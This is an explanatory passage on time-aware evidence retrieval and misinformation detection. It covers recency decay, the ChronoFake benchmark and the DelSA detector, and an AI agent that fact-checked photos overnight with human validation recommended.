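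*Chronofy* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of ranking evidence on 897 questions about news. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash answered each question after reading five retrieved passages. The second column shows how often retrieval found the right evidence.

| Ranking | Right evidence in the top five | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 34.1% | 45.0% |
| Preference for the newest | 20.0% | 38.1% |
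| Preference for the time the question is about | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| The same, with the time extracted automatically | 33.7% | 45.9% |

Preferring new passages lowered accuracy by about seven points, because many questions were about earlier events. Preferring passages from the time a question asked about helped, but in the third row the researchers supplied that time. A program could extract it for only 37.8% of the questions, so most of the advantage disappeared when the program supplied the times instead.

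Age can still be useful when the ranking also takes account of content. Syed and colleagues multiply an item's reliability and its match to the query by

exp(−β × age),

where β is a decay rate for that kind of fact. With a β of 0.1 per day, an item keeps 37% of its weight after ten days. With a β of zero it never loses any.

On GDELT, a large record of political events, the mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the position of the right answer) was 0.197 when age was ignored, 0.105 when only recency counted and 0.293 with the best decay rate. Reports of fighting needed faster decay than diplomatic statements. In hospital records, diagnoses needed no decay and laboratory results needed the most. The researchers tried several rates on the test queries and highlighted the best, so an operator who has to choose a rate in advance may gain less.

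For misinformation, the relevant date is often when the event in the claim happened. If somebody presents a 2013 flood photo as current, the most useful evidence is from 2013, and a store that deletes its oldest entries would have lost it.

### Evidence from the wrong period

Evidence can match a claim closely and still come from the wrong time. *Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that the politician Adam Schiff described President Trump's call with Ukraine's president before the White House released a memorandum of it. Both events happened, but the White House released the memorandum a day before Schiff described the call. A detector that checks each event separately will confirm both and miss the false order.

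Recurring events make the problem worse. If a company has recalled baby formula in two years, a similarity search may return evidence about the wrong recall. The evidence then supports each part of the article even though the article as a whole is false. The researchers call this the "evidence coherence trap".

The ChronoFake benchmark contains 30,706 articles built from dated events on Wikipedia. Every event is real, and an article is false only if it misstates the order in which they happened. Some true articles are chronological and others use flashbacks, so a detector cannot succeed just by checking whether the narration is in order.

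The researchers also built a detector, DelSA, which works in four steps:

1. A language model lists the events in the article and infers the order in which the article claims they happened.
2. A search of a Wikipedia store finds candidate evidence for each event, using similarity of meaning and shared names.
3. The language model scores each candidate on six criteria, including whether its date fits the rest of the story, and a small trained network chooses one.
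4. A classifier compares the article's order with the order of the dates in the chosen evidence.

In the Schiff example, the article places Schiff's account first and the memorandum second, but the evidence shows the opposite order. Each event is one position out of place, and the classifier receives this displacement as a sign of a false chronology.

During training, DelSA also maintains a written rulebook for choosing evidence. The language model adds the reason as a general rule when new evidence corrects a wrong verdict, and adds a warning when new evidence makes a right verdict wrong. The rulebook stays fixed once the detector is in use. DelSA did better than existing methods on ChronoFake and remained competitive on two older fake news collections.

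ChronoFake isolates errors about time, so it does not measure how common they are among real rumours. DelSA uses fixed text patterns to read dates from the evidence, so it cannot date an event if the chosen sentence contains no explicit date. An operator can make dating events easier by storing both the event date and the publication date with each fact-check. For a fact that has changed, such as the baby-formula recall, the operator can keep the old entry and link it to its replacement.

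### A fact-checking agent with and without earlier checks

A current agent can look for new evidence outside its store. Caulfield (2026), in *Manual fact-checking is over*, describes leaving such an agent to check 82 photos from X overnight. Many were variations on images that fact-checkers had already examined, and some were the same photos that somebody had debunked ten years earlier. In those cases the agent found and reused the old work. Human fact-checkers do this too, though they sometimes spend an hour on a new check before finding the old one.

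Other photos had no earlier check. One post claimed to show Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children in 2004, buying the video game *San Andreas*. The agent found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also identified Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them, which were not released until June 2005. Neither fact came from a similar rumour, so a detector limited to past examples could not have used them.

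Caulfield considers the checks far better than almost any person could produce, but says they still need human validation. Caulfield's post does not include an error rate or the number of the 82 photos that had earlier checks. An overnight run is too slow to judge every post as it arrives, so such an agent is better suited to posts that a faster detector has flagged or failed to match.

The system can add each finished check to the store and match it to later variations of the photo. It would also apply a wrong check to close matches, as a verdict cache would, so a person should validate each check first, even though this delays its use while the rumour is still spreading.
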